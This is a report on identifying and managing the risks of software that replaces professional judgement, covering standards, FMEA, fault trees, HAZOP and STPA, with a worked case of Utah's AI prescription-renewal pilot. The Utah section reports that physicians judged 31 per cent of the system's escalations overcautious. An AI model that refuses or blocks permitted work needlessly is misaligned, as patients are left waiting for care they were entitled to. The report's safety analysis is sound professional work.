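# Identifying and managing the risks of software that exercises human-like judgement

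## What these systems do and how hazards are normally analysed

A system with human-like judgement is software whose output replaces a trained person's conclusion. Such systems read medical scans, renew prescriptions, rank job applicants and sort insurance claims. Some only advise a professional, while others decide cases without anyone checking the result. A wrong output can injure someone or make them lose money or a job, so builders and buyers need ways to find the dangers beforehand and judge how large they are. Most of the methods come from engineering. Makers of medical devices have long had to apply them to software, and the terms in their standards also apply, less exactly, to benefit claims and lawsuits.

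### Tasks without a complete specification

A laboratory can measure the error of an instrument such as a thermometer by comparing its readings with those of a more accurate one. A calculator that multiplies a child's weight by a dose per kilogram follows a written rule for every possible input, so anyone can check its answer by hand. Judgement is harder to check because no written rule settles every case, and competent experts sometimes disagree about the same case.

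A radiologist must decide whether a faint shadow on a chest scan is a growth or a blood vessel seen end-on. She has guidelines for what to do about a growth of a given size, but they don't settle whether this shadow is one, and a colleague may read it differently. A lawyer sorting documents for a lawsuit decides whether an email asked for legal advice or merely copied in a lawyer on a business matter. If it asked for advice, the other side may have no right to see it. A benefits officer decides whether two people who share a house live together as a couple, which can change what the state owes them. Statutes and precedents give the lawyer and the benefits officer considerable guidance, but still leave room for judgement.

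To measure how often scan-reading software is wrong, a tester must first choose whether to compare its readings with the majority view of a panel, the opinion of one senior specialist, or what later happened to the patient. The same software may have a different error rate depending on the comparison.

Developers usually build such systems with machine learning. In draft guidance on medical devices, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) defines machine learning as a function that can learn from input data instead of strictly following specific instructions. Commonly, the developer collects past cases together with the experts' answers, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs come close to those answers. A tester then tries the model on separate cases. Whether software exercises human-like judgement depends on its task, not on the technique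 used to build it. A hand-written points table can stand in for an official's judgement, and a learned model can do something close to plain measurement, such as counting cells on a slide.

### From advice to unsupervised decision

The same scan-reading model can support a radiologist's own reading or replace it, and the risks depend on which it does. The final version of the guidance, which ISO (2026) published in June as ISO/TS 24971-2, includes a scale of autonomy in Annex D, although the document does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a commentary on the specification, describes six levels, from Level 0, "Manual Support", to Level 5, "Full Autonomy" with continuous learning. At Level 5, the model keeps changing as new patients' data come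 in.

Annex D sets this scale beside an older breakdown of tasks. *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), lists four functions in that breakdown: monitoring, generating options, selecting one, and executing it. Software can take over some of these and leave the rest to a person. A program that watches for expiring prescriptions is monitoring. If it also lists renewal, a changed dose and a doctor's appointment as possibilities, it is generating options. If it recommends one, it is selecting, and if it sends the order to the pharmacy, it is executing. IEC expects that more autonomy could move the operator from hands-on work to supervision. It also lists lower overall risk as a possible reason for adding autonomy, so a higher level on the scale does not by itself mean that a device is more dangerous.

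Radiology illustrates the steps between the two ends. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* describes a range that begins with the radiologist working alone. In the next step, software marks possible lesions, but the report is still entirely the radiologist's. The software then becomes an additional tool, and the radiologist supervises everything it does. After that, it separates normal from abnormal scans, and the radiologist validates the result, focusing on the abnormal ones. Next, the software acts autonomously, and the radiologist approves only complex cases. In the final step, no one validates the software's work.

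That radiological range also has six steps, but the last is numbered 4. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes Level 4 in surgery as "high-level autonomy" and puts full autonomy at Level 5. The meanings of Level 2 differ even more. For a surgical robot it means autonomy over a task, whereas in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* it covers software that recommends and never acts without a clinician's explicit approval. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a level number without knowing which scale the seller is using.

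Even a named scale combines several properties into one number. Level 5 in Annex D combines acting without supervision with continuous learning, although a model that never changes can act unsupervised and one that changes daily can be limited to giving advice. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four things separately for clinical robots: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend; how far the work proceeds without continuous human input; and who approves high-risk actions and remains accountable. An older ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan makes a distinction that a coarser scale can miss. As summarised in *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*, a machine at his Level 5 acts only if the user approves, while a machine at Level 6 acts unless the user vetoes the action within a limited time.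 The Level 6 machine will therefore go ahead if the user is too busy to respond.

### Users and affected parties

The user is the person, professional or lay, who operates the system or receives its output. An affected party is anyone whose interests the output changes, whether or not they use the system or know that it exists. For scan-reading software, the radiologist is the user and the patient is an affected party. For software that assesses benefit claims, the official is the user, and the claimant and perhaps the claimant's children are affected parties. Someone who types their own symptoms into a program is both. Some affected parties are easy to miss. For example, when software moves a patient up a waiting list, the patients they overtake wait longer.

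The distinction matters because the user can see the output and question it, while the affected party may only receive a letter, or may never get an appointment. Medical-device practice protects both in principle, since ISO requires manufacturers to protect patients, users and other people, as well as property and the environment.

### Hazard, harm and two meanings of risk

The basic terms come from ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), known as ISO 14971. A manufacturer who follows this standard starts from the intended use, which is the task, users, population and setting for which it designed and tested the device. The manufacturer then identifies the device's hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and monitors whether the controls work. The risk that remains after the controls are in place is the residual risk.

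A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people to a hazard. For example, an infusion pump pushes a drug into a vein at a set rate, and may be used to give a patient morphine after an operation. The morphine is a hazard even when everything works, because too much of it stops a person's breathing. If a nurse types 50 millilitres an hour instead of 5 and the pump starts at that rate, the patient is in a hazardous situation but has not yet come to harm. She comes to harm if her breathing fails before somebody notices. A barrier is anything put in place to stop such an error from causing harm, such as a dose limit in the pump's software.

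The Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy, points out that harm can itself be a chain of events. For example, slow breathing deprives the brain of oxygen, the lack of oxygen damages the brain, and the damage may kill the patient. The analyst has to decide which of these events to rate.

Sources differ on what counts as a hazard when software produces only information. MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices* counts a software error as a hazard. The Johner Institute objects that incorrect information harms nobody directly and is only one element in a chain of causes. It reports that many companies therefore use a strict definition, which reserves the word for the last element before the hazardous situation. It also describes a looser definition as useful. Under this one, a device's outward behaviour is a hazard if it causes or contributes to harm. The institute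 regards both definitions as consistent with ISO 14971. A scan report that misses a tumour is a hazard under the loose definition but only a cause under the strict one. The choice of definition matters little as long as the analyst records the whole sequence, from the false report through the doctor who trusts it to the untreated disease.

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. This is the probability of the harm, not of the fault that could lead to it. A pump that often fails while an attentive nurse is present may therefore pose less risk than one that rarely fails but does so when no one is there to notice.

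Outsourced Pharma (2021), a trade publication, notes that the current edition no longer limits harm to physical injury, so a leak of medical records now qualifies. But the definition still refers to health, property and the environment, and a wrongly refused benefit or a lost job offer fits it poorly. Using the scheme for welfare or hiring therefore requires adding lost income and lost opportunity to the list of harms, though the chain and the two components of risk can stay as they are.

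ISO also publishes a different definition. ISO 31000, its general standard on risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies risk management to AI, define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO considers this definition useful for organisational or business risk management and keeps probability and severity for medical devices. The choice of definition matters to people who are harmed. Suppose an insurer's software wrongly refuses some valid claims for treatment, and hardly anyone appeals. If the insurer's objectives are low costs and few lawsuits, an uncontested refusal threatens neither and may even lower costs. Under ISO 14971, the patient who goes untreated has suffered a harm, with a probability and a severity, whether or not she complains.

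An insurer could make paying every valid claim one of its objectives, and the broader definition would then cover her case. But her protection would depend on the insurer's choice. The broader definition is sensible for a company's board, which also has to think about exchange rates and competitors, but it is a poor starting point for protecting people outside the company.

### FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP

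Structured methods of searching for hazards came into use after the Second World War. BSI, the British standards body, attributes this largely to the growth of aviation and aerospace and to concern about nuclear power stations. Three of these methods can be tried on the morphine pump, with illustrative numbers.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. The analyst lists the components, asks how each can fail, and traces what the failure would do to the pump and then to the patient. Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. Suppose a broken clamp, which lets the drug run freely into the vein, scores 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 3 for detection, giving a product of 60. A battery gauge that reads too high scores 4, 6 and 3, giving 72. The gauge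 then ranks above a fault that can kill, so a careful team also looks at severity on its own. FMEA also handles failures one at a time, so it can miss an accident that happens only when two occur together.

A fault tree handles combinations by working in the opposite direction. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top, here an overdose of morphine, and asks what could bring it about. An OR gate means that any one of the events beneath it is enough; an AND gate means that all of them must occur. Our pump has two routes to an overdose, joined by an OR gate:

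- The nurse enters too high a rate (1 infusion in 1,000) AND the dose limit fails to block it (1 time in 20). Multiplying the two gives 5 in 100,000.
- The motor runs too fast (1 infusion in 100,000) AND the flow monitor fails to stop it (1 time in 100). Multiplying gives 1 in 10 million.

When the probabilities are this small, those entering an OR gate can be added, which gives 5.01 overdoses per 100,000 infusions. A hospital that runs 200,000 infusions a year should expect about ten overdoses. If one in ten causes serious injury before a nurse steps in, that is about one serious injury a year. Under ISO 14971, the risk is this rate of injury combined with the injury's severity. The tree also shows where to spend money. A motor that never failed would remove about 0.2 per cent of the overdoses, whereas a dose limit that let through half as many wrong entries would remove nearly half.

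Multiplying the probabilities at an AND gate, however, assumes that the two events are independent. Suppose that one wrong entry in ten comes from a faulty drug list stored in the pump, and that the dose limit relies on the same list. The limit will never block those entries, and it will still miss one in twenty of the rest, so it fails in 14.5 per cent of cases instead of 5. The expected overdoses rise from about ten a year to about 29, although no component has become less reliable on its own, because the original tree left out the shared drug list.

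Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, class both FMEA and fault trees among methods that focus on the failure of components. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) begins instead with what is supposed to happen. A team takes each intended flow in the design and applies a fixed list of guide words to it, asking what each deviation would mean, what could cause it and what protection exists. For the flow of morphine from the pump to the vein, part of the worksheet might look like this:

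| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No morphine reaches the vein | Closed clamp | Untreated pain | Blockage alarm |
| More | Morphine flows too fast | Extra zero in the rate | Breathing slows or stops | Dose limit |
| Less | Morphine flows too slowly | Kinked tube | Pain returns | Pressure alarm |
| Reverse | Blood enters the tube | Drop in pump pressure | Clot in the line | One-way valve |
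| Other than | Another drug flows | Wrong syringe | Depends on the drug | Barcode check |

Working through the deliberately dull guide words makes the team consider deviations that nobody would have raised spontaneously, although the quality of the answers still depends on who is on the team. Stefanakos and colleagues used SHARD, a descendant of HAZOP adapted to computer-based systems, on a robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. Its guide words are omission, commission, early, late and value, and the analyst applies them to information and actions instead of the liquids a chemical engineer would analyse with HAZOP. "Value" means that the information or the physical output is wrong, for instance a misread sensor or too much force. To use that guide word, an analyst must know what the right value would have been. This is easy for the pump, because a doctor has already prescribed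 the rate.

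## Why conventional hazard analysis falls short when software exercises judgement

FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP suit the morphine pump well. A doctor's prescription specifies the correct rate, an alarm or a nurse can detect a wrong one, and engineers know roughly how often a motor fails. The pump also works much the same in its third year as in its first, and any harm it does is physical. An analyst cannot count on any of these conditions when software exercises judgement, and such software can harm people even when every part works as built.

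### Harm from a system that meets its specification

The specification for a system with human-like judgement usually describes a measurable stand-in for the judgement the buyer wants. Suppose a welfare agency wants software to replace benefits officers in deciding who lives together as a couple. The developer trains a model to reproduce officers' past decisions, and the contract requires 95 per cent agreement with them on a separate set of cases. The model reaches 97 per cent. But the officers had often mistaken live-in carers for partners, and the model repeats the mistake. A disabled woman loses her benefit because the model classes her carer as her partner.

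An FMEA would not find this, because no component failed. A HAZOP would not find it either if the team used the contract to define what should happen. The team could change the intended output to "the correct decision", but then somebody would have to work out the correct decision in each case, which is what the agency bought the software to do.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that AI developers often confuse meeting a requirement with being safe. Requirements express what stakeholders want from a system, while safety means that the system does not harm people, property or the environment. A system can meet its requirements and still cause harm, so safety engineers also look for harms that arise when it works exactly as specified. Developers skip this work when they treat a system working as intended as proof that it is safe.

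A model can also test well while basing its answers on irrelevant features. BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a program trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Many of the wolves stood in snow, and the program relied on the snow instead of the animal. If the test photographs come from the same collection, such a program can pass and still mistake a husky in snow for a wolf.

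### Errors that nobody notices

When a clamp blocks a pump's tube, the pressure rises and an alarm sounds, but a report that wrongly calls a scan normal looks exactly like a correct one.

Suppose software reads 10,000 chest scans, of which 100 show a tumour. It finds 95 of the tumours and correctly clears 95 per cent of the healthy patients, as the manufacturer promised. It therefore issues 9,410 normal reports, five of them wrong. If a radiologist rechecks 200 of these reports at random, she has about a one in ten chance of seeing any of the five. The missed tumours may be found a year or two later, perhaps at another hospital, whose staff may not think to tell the first.

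Hiring software can leave even less evidence, because an employer learns how well the people it hired do their jobs but not how the rejected applicants would have done.

In the last draft of its specification on machine learning, ISO asks manufacturers to include "silent" failures, which the device does not communicate to the user, when they evaluate overall residual risk. This is sensible, but manufacturers still have to find out how often these failures happen. In the example above, they would have to recheck thousands of normal reports or follow patients for years.

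### Failure rates and independence

Hardware parts wear out or break at random, and engineers can measure how often. Khlaaf points out that software fails systematically instead. A design defect produces the same fault whenever certain conditions arise, and only a change to the design removes it. She concludes that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible.

Software can still have an error rate, because patients arrive in an unpredictable order and a hospital can count how often a model is wrong about them. But the rate depends on the patients as well as the model. Suppose a model gives the wrong dose to 1 per cent of patients under 80 and 20 per cent of those aged 80 or over. It will be wrong for about 2 per cent of patients in a hospital where 5 per cent are 80 or over, and for 8.6 per cent in a hospital where 40 per cent are. An analyst who copies the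 first hospital's figure into the second hospital's fault tree will underestimate the error rate by a factor of more than four. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used in testing and the data the system receives in use.

The assumption that barriers fail independently is no safer. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, analyses an imaginary self-driving factory vehicle. Chambers, a scientist at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which starts with the frequency of a dangerous event and multiplies it by the chance that each barrier fails. In his example, the vehicle makes a dangerous navigation error once in ten years. Four barriers stand between that error and a collision:

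| Barrier | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Software that detects abnormal behaviour | 1 in 10 |
| Operator with a remote override | 1 in 10 |
| Separate laser-based collision avoidance | 1 in 100 |
| Emergency stop button | 1 in 10 |

Multiplying all the figures together gives one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target of one in 100,000. Chambers warns that the detection software may fail together with the main AI if both learned from similar data, but the calculation still gives it full credit. Without that credit, the result only just meets the target. The stop button also needs a person to press it, and if that person is the operator who should use the override, a single lapse of attention defeats both. Counting the two as one barrier that fails one time in ten, and still leaving out the detection software, gives one collision every 10,000 years, ten times the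 target rate.

A hospital can make the same mistake by buying a second program to check prescriptions from the first. If both developers used records with very few patients over 85, the first program may prescribe a dose that is dangerous for a woman of 90 and the second may approve it, even though neither has malfunctioned.

### One model at many sites

Sharing a model between hospitals creates a similar dependence. BSI warns that amplified errors in an AI system could cause "large-scale harm to patients", though it gives no figures. An invented example shows how this could happen even if the model is better than the doctors it replaces.

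Suppose 100 hospitals each scan 200 patients with lung tumours a year, 20,000 in all. Radiologists miss one tumour in 20, and different radiologists miss different ones. One tumour in 100 has an unusual shape, but radiologists spot these as often as the others. They therefore miss 1,000 tumours a year, including about ten of the 200 unusual ones. The hospitals then all switch to the same model, which misses only 2 per cent of the ordinary tumours, or 396, but all 200 unusual ones. The total number missed falls from 1,000 to 596.

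Most patients are better off, but for a patient with an unusual tumour the chance of a miss has risen from 5 per cent to 100 per cent. A second opinion from another hospital won't help if that hospital uses the same model. Under the old arrangement, a second radiologist reading independently would have reduced the 1,000 misses to 50. Running the model again on the same scans still leaves 596. Similarly, a job applicant whom one recruiter rejects can try another employer, but will probably be rejected again if every employer uses the same ranking software.

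Real radiologists are not fully independent, because they learn from similar textbooks and some tumours are hard for everyone to see. A second reading would therefore catch fewer missed tumours than the example suggests. A shared model also has the advantage that correcting it once corrects it everywhere, but somebody must first discover the error. Each hospital in the example misses only two unusual tumours a year, so nobody is likely to notice a pattern unless the hospitals pool their cases.

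### Behaviour that changes after release

Manufacturers analyse a device before they sell it and again when they change its design. This schedule is inadequate for a model that keeps learning from new patients, because its behaviour can change at any time. A model that never changes can also become dangerous.

Suppose a model approves renewals of a heart drug. Two years after its release, cardiologists lower the maximum dose for patients with weak kidneys, but the model keeps approving the old one. If the manufacturer tests it again on the original cases, it will score as well as before, because the expert answers to those cases are also out of date. Retraining it on recent prescriptions may not help, because if doctors signed most of its approvals without checking them, the records will show the old dose as the doctors' own choice.

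ISO uses "drift" for slow, unintended changes in a device's performance. In its drafts, it asks manufacturers to consider whether they need to monitor performance after release, and to set criteria for starting retraining if it is needed to manage risk. It also suggests periodic testing with new test data. For the heart drug, such testing would work only if the experts who supplied the new answers followed the new guideline. Chambers adds that reassessing a system at fixed intervals, or after a trigger such as an incident, can miss some risks that vary over time.

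### Harm without injury

Severity scales for medical devices typically run from temporary discomfort to death. Suppose an employer asks for software that favours applicants with unbroken careers. The software works as ordered and ranks a man who spent three years caring for his father near the bottom. He loses an interview he might otherwise have had, but the scale has no suitable level for that loss. A team that rates it as negligible has no reason to look for a remedy.

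*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) uses a wider list of losses, including discriminatory service and effects on society such as polarisation. It applies the list to a chatbot that recommends walking trails. One hazard it identifies is that the chatbot could send people into ecologically sensitive areas. The walkers might be delighted with the recommendation, so the developer could not learn about the damage from their satisfaction.

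Such losses are easy to add to a worksheet but harder to rate. A team must decide whether a lost interview is worse than a mild rash, and engineers have no agreed answer.

### AAMI TIR34971 and ISO/TS 24971-2

The most detailed response from standards bodies has come in medicine. The American Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) developed TIR34971:2023 with BSI, which published the same text as a British Standard. According to AAMI (2023), the document grew out of a 2022 report that the US Food and Drug Administration had recognised as guidance. It leaves the ISO 14971 process unchanged and adds advice and examples for machine learning. BSI says this advice is needed because manufacturers usually identify risks from clinical knowledge and experience with similar devices, and they may lack that experience with AI.

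ISO/TS 24971-2:2026 builds on that text and also leaves the process unchanged. In the last draft before publication, ISO states that the existing techniques of risk analysis "can also be applied" to devices with machine learning. Several of its recommendations nevertheless address the broken assumptions. If a device performs worse for some groups of patients, the manufacturer can restrict the device's intended use. The manufacturer should also set the acceptance criteria while developing the concept, because test results might otherwise influence them. To check for bias, it can submit a patient's record, resubmit it with a different age or gender, and compare the two diagnoses, bearing in mind that some diseases do depend on age or gender.

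When a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of a harm, ISO recommends rating the risk by severity alone. This prevents anyone from dismissing a fatal error as improbable without evidence. But it gives a fatal error that happens weekly the same rating as one that might happen once in a century, so it doesn't help much in deciding which to fix first.

NSF considers Annex B the most useful part of the published specification. Its 15-row table links hazards to the events that could follow, the resulting harm and possible controls. The subjects include data quality, overfitting (when a model fits its training data too closely to work well on new data), bias and users' excessive trust. A manufacturer of scan-reading software could start with the entry on excessive trust and work out what would happen if a tired radiologist accepted a false normal report. Annex C is a catalogue of questions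 about a device's safety. The document rightly warns against using it as a checklist, since a team can answer every question and still miss a hazard specific to its own hospital.

NSF criticises the specification for rarely telling manufacturers what limits to set. For example, the specification mentions thresholds for detecting drift and the number of patients needed for a test, but doesn't develop either. NSF also observes that the guidance fits devices with a limited range of outputs and a definable right answer. The guidance is therefore weakest where experts disagree about the answer, which is common when software exercises judgement.

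The specification excludes large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and produce text themselves, and other generative AI, which produces new content such as images. ISO added this exclusion to the scope late, between its drafts of August 2025 and February 2026. NSF calls it "conceptually leaky" and, on a strict reading, self-contradictory, because these models meet the document's own definition of machine learning. The charge of contradiction seems unfair, as a document about machine learning can leave out one kind of it. The complaint about the boundary is stronger. For example, a language model that reads referral letters and answers only "urgent" or "routine" would be excluded because of its technology, even though its task and two possible outputs resemble those of devices the specification covers. NSF says that manufacturers will have to draw the line themselves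 and justify it in their risk files. ISO 14971 applies to the device wherever they draw it, so manufacturers of excluded devices have the same duties but less guidance on how to meet them.

### Adapting the old methods or starting from the whole system

Khlaaf considers FMEA and fault trees unsuitable for AI-based systems. Her argument is strongest against FMEA used alone, which can miss harm caused by interactions between components that are each working properly. She also notes that developers design how a model learns but not what it learns, so careful engineering of the surrounding software cannot guarantee the model's behaviour. The IET, a British engineering institution, reaches a similar view in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). Safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system behaves predictably and that all its behaviour is safe,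 and the IET sees a need for alternative arguments where AI is involved.

Khlaaf proposes instead assessing the whole system within an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which it should work properly. The idea comes from self-driving cars, which may be safe on a motorway in clear weather but not in a city or in snow. For software that exercises judgement, the description would include the application, the people involved and characteristics such as disability or migration status. A general-purpose model would need a separate assessment for each use. Assessing one use at a time makes the problem manageable, because nobody can list every harm that such a model might do in every setting. But her method still scores each hazard by multiplying probability by severity, although she says that analysts cannot quantify novel AI failures the way they quantify failures of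 conventional control systems.

Chambers wants to keep the familiar methods and extend them. His version of HAZOP adds guide words such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". For the factory vehicle, "misinterpretation" raises the possibility that the vehicle mistakes a reflective floor for open space. A team applying "overconfidence" to the welfare software could ask what happens when the model is 99 per cent certain that a carer is a partner. The great advantage is that safety engineers already know how to run a HAZOP and can start at once, with AI specialists in the room.

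The extended FMECA, a scored form of FMEA, has the same weakness as the scores for the pump's clamp and battery gauge. Chambers gives a deliberate attack on the vehicle's sensors the maximum severity of 10, but its total score of 160 is lower than the 168 for a path-planning fault that mainly causes slow or erratic routes. Scoring frequency also requires evidence that may not exist for a new AI system. Chambers presents the approach as an initial step and suggests it could help with simple AI systems. HSE funded the work, but the slides carry a disclaimer that they do not necessarily reflect its policy.

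Hong and colleagues favour a modified form of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which works backwards from losses and examines people and procedures as well as software. For the trail chatbot, they identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. The analysis also showed that they had designed a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot but had no procedure to ensure that anyone checked it regularly. A component-by-component search could easily have missed this, since the dashboard itself worked.

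But the length of their list proves little, because they did not check it against harms that later occurred. They acknowledge that STPA normally takes a lot of time and expertise. To reduce the work, they had a language model suggest many of the stakeholders, losses and hazards, and people reviewed the results. That makes the analysis practical for small developers, but it also means relying on another system with human-like judgement to find hazards, and the reviewers may not notice what that system left out.

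Hong's team and Khlaaf wrote position papers, and Chambers's worksheets are conceptual, so none of them shows that one method finds more real hazards than another. But their proposals are easier to combine than the dispute suggests. If a hospital connected a dosing model to the morphine pump, a fault tree would still be the right way to study the motor and the flow monitor. Guide words could help the team imagine how the model might misread a patient's record. The team would have to analyse the ward as well as the device to discover that the only nurse able to override the dose is looking after 30 other patients.

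## Methods for finding hazards, applied to automated prescription renewal

Utah's prescription renewal pilot is a good case for trying these methods together because the state has published unusually detailed documents about it. In January 2026, Utah announced the pilot, in which software from Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Officials called it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The service had already gone live in mid-December, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

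### The Utah pilot

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, it is the version that the parties signed in October 2025. Doctronic's system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances such as opioids. The list of permitted drugs has 192 entries, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by telehealth.

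To request a renewal, the patient creates an account, proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose, then looks up her prescriptions through Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records between clinicians and pharmacies. It asks how well the drug is working and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It also asks about her other medicines and any blood tests she should have had. It then compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to her pharmacy or passes the case to a physician.

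The system must escalate a case if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, conflicting information or signs of a complication. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. But if the system cannot identify the patient or read the label, it only tells her that it cannot help and gives her an address for technical support.

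Under the signed agreement, physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, although 250 patients are too few to reveal much about rare errors. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Two press accounts differ from the agreement, though the state can amend the plan in writing. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10 per cent sample.

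Becker's Hospital Review reports, citing Politico, that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a physician. The agreement does not require this insurance, and the state later objected to terms of service in which the company disclaimed liability for malpractice.

### Physician agreement in the first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results for the first five months, when physicians still checked every renewal in advance. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Press reports of the state's data give two different measures of how often physicians agreed with the recommended renewals, 91 and 97 per cent.

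The first physician to review a renewal agreed with it in 91 per cent of cases, according to both Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9 per cent, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. The 97 per cent figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it. For every 1,000 requests, the system would have recommended 720 renewals, of which the first physician would have accepted about 655 and queried 65. The second would have accepted about 43 of those 65, leaving 22 that neither accepted.

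The 91 per cent figure is more informative. Only disputed cases went to a second physician, so a second opinion could raise the rate of agreement but never lower it. If the first physician wrongly accepted a renewal, nobody else checked it.

A more serious limitation of both figures is that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, the system and the physician could both miss it, and the case would count as agreement. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other. This suggests that many of the disagreements were over cases on which doctors differ anyway, but it does not show that the renewals were safe.

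Physicians considered 69 per cent of the escalations appropriate and 31 per cent overcautious. The state welcomed this caution in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. Fewer patients would then wait for a physician, but the published rates of agreement would no longer describe the system in use.

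The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported after about three months that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the state of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disputed cases as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The lack of reported incidents is mildly reassuring, but a patient who becomes ill two months after a renewal may not suspect the drug.

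### Objections from clinicians

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of the pilot only after it started. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions with other drugs and whether the treatment still works. They warned that patients who keep renewing without this reassessment may remain on outdated treatment for months or years.

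Officials refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. Physician approval is a good answer for the first phase, but it does not address the board's objection to the later phases, in which most patients would get a renewal without a physician's reassessment.

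The American College of Physicians also wrote to the board, pointing out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a condition is getting worse. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises a commentary noting that physicians also use the expiry of a prescription to bring patients in for a check-up on other problems. Automation could remove that visit even if every renewal were correct.

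These objections compare the system with a careful physician, but many patients cannot easily see one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 22.1 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with limited review of each patient. A system that asks every patient about side effects may be an improvement on that, but the pilot's published results do not compare the two.

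State of Utah officials say an independent evaluation has since begun. The Stanford summary had criticised the pilot for lacking one. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that Utah had kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from the list. The article gave no newer rates of agreement. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that by October the state's experiment also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI. Nolla, whose system prescribes acne treatments, met the medical board before the state approved it, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

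### Losses and control in STPA

The following analysis uses the Utah pilot as an illustration. It is not a finding about Doctronic's product, which may have protections that the public documents do not describe.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or software, acts on something and relies on feedback to decide what to do next. Poor feedback can lead a controller to take an unsafe action that causes an accident, even if no component has failed. The analyst defines the losses to prevent, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe control actions and works out what could cause them.

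For prescription renewal, the losses might be:

- injury or death from a drug that the patient should no longer take, or should take at a different dose;
- injury or death because the patient runs out of a drug she needs;
- injury to someone else, such as a baby exposed to a drug before birth;
- an illness that goes untreated because the patient missed the visit at which a doctor would have found it.

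If the analyst left out the second loss, the analysis would favour a system that refused every request. The fourth loss can occur without any error in the renewal itself. The analyst next describes the conditions that could lead to each loss, such as a patient having a supply of a drug that is unsafe for her. STPA calls such a condition a "hazard", although it is closer to what ISO 14971 calls a "hazardous situation".

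The control structure shows who can act and what information they have:

| Controller | Possible actions | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| State office | Change or end the pilot | Monthly reports, complaints |
| Doctronic's system | Renew, refuse or pass to a physician | Photograph, prescription history, patient's answers |
| Doctronic's physician | Approve, question or refuse | Mainly what the system has gathered |
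| Pharmacist | Dispense or refer to a physician | The renewal, the pharmacy's own records |
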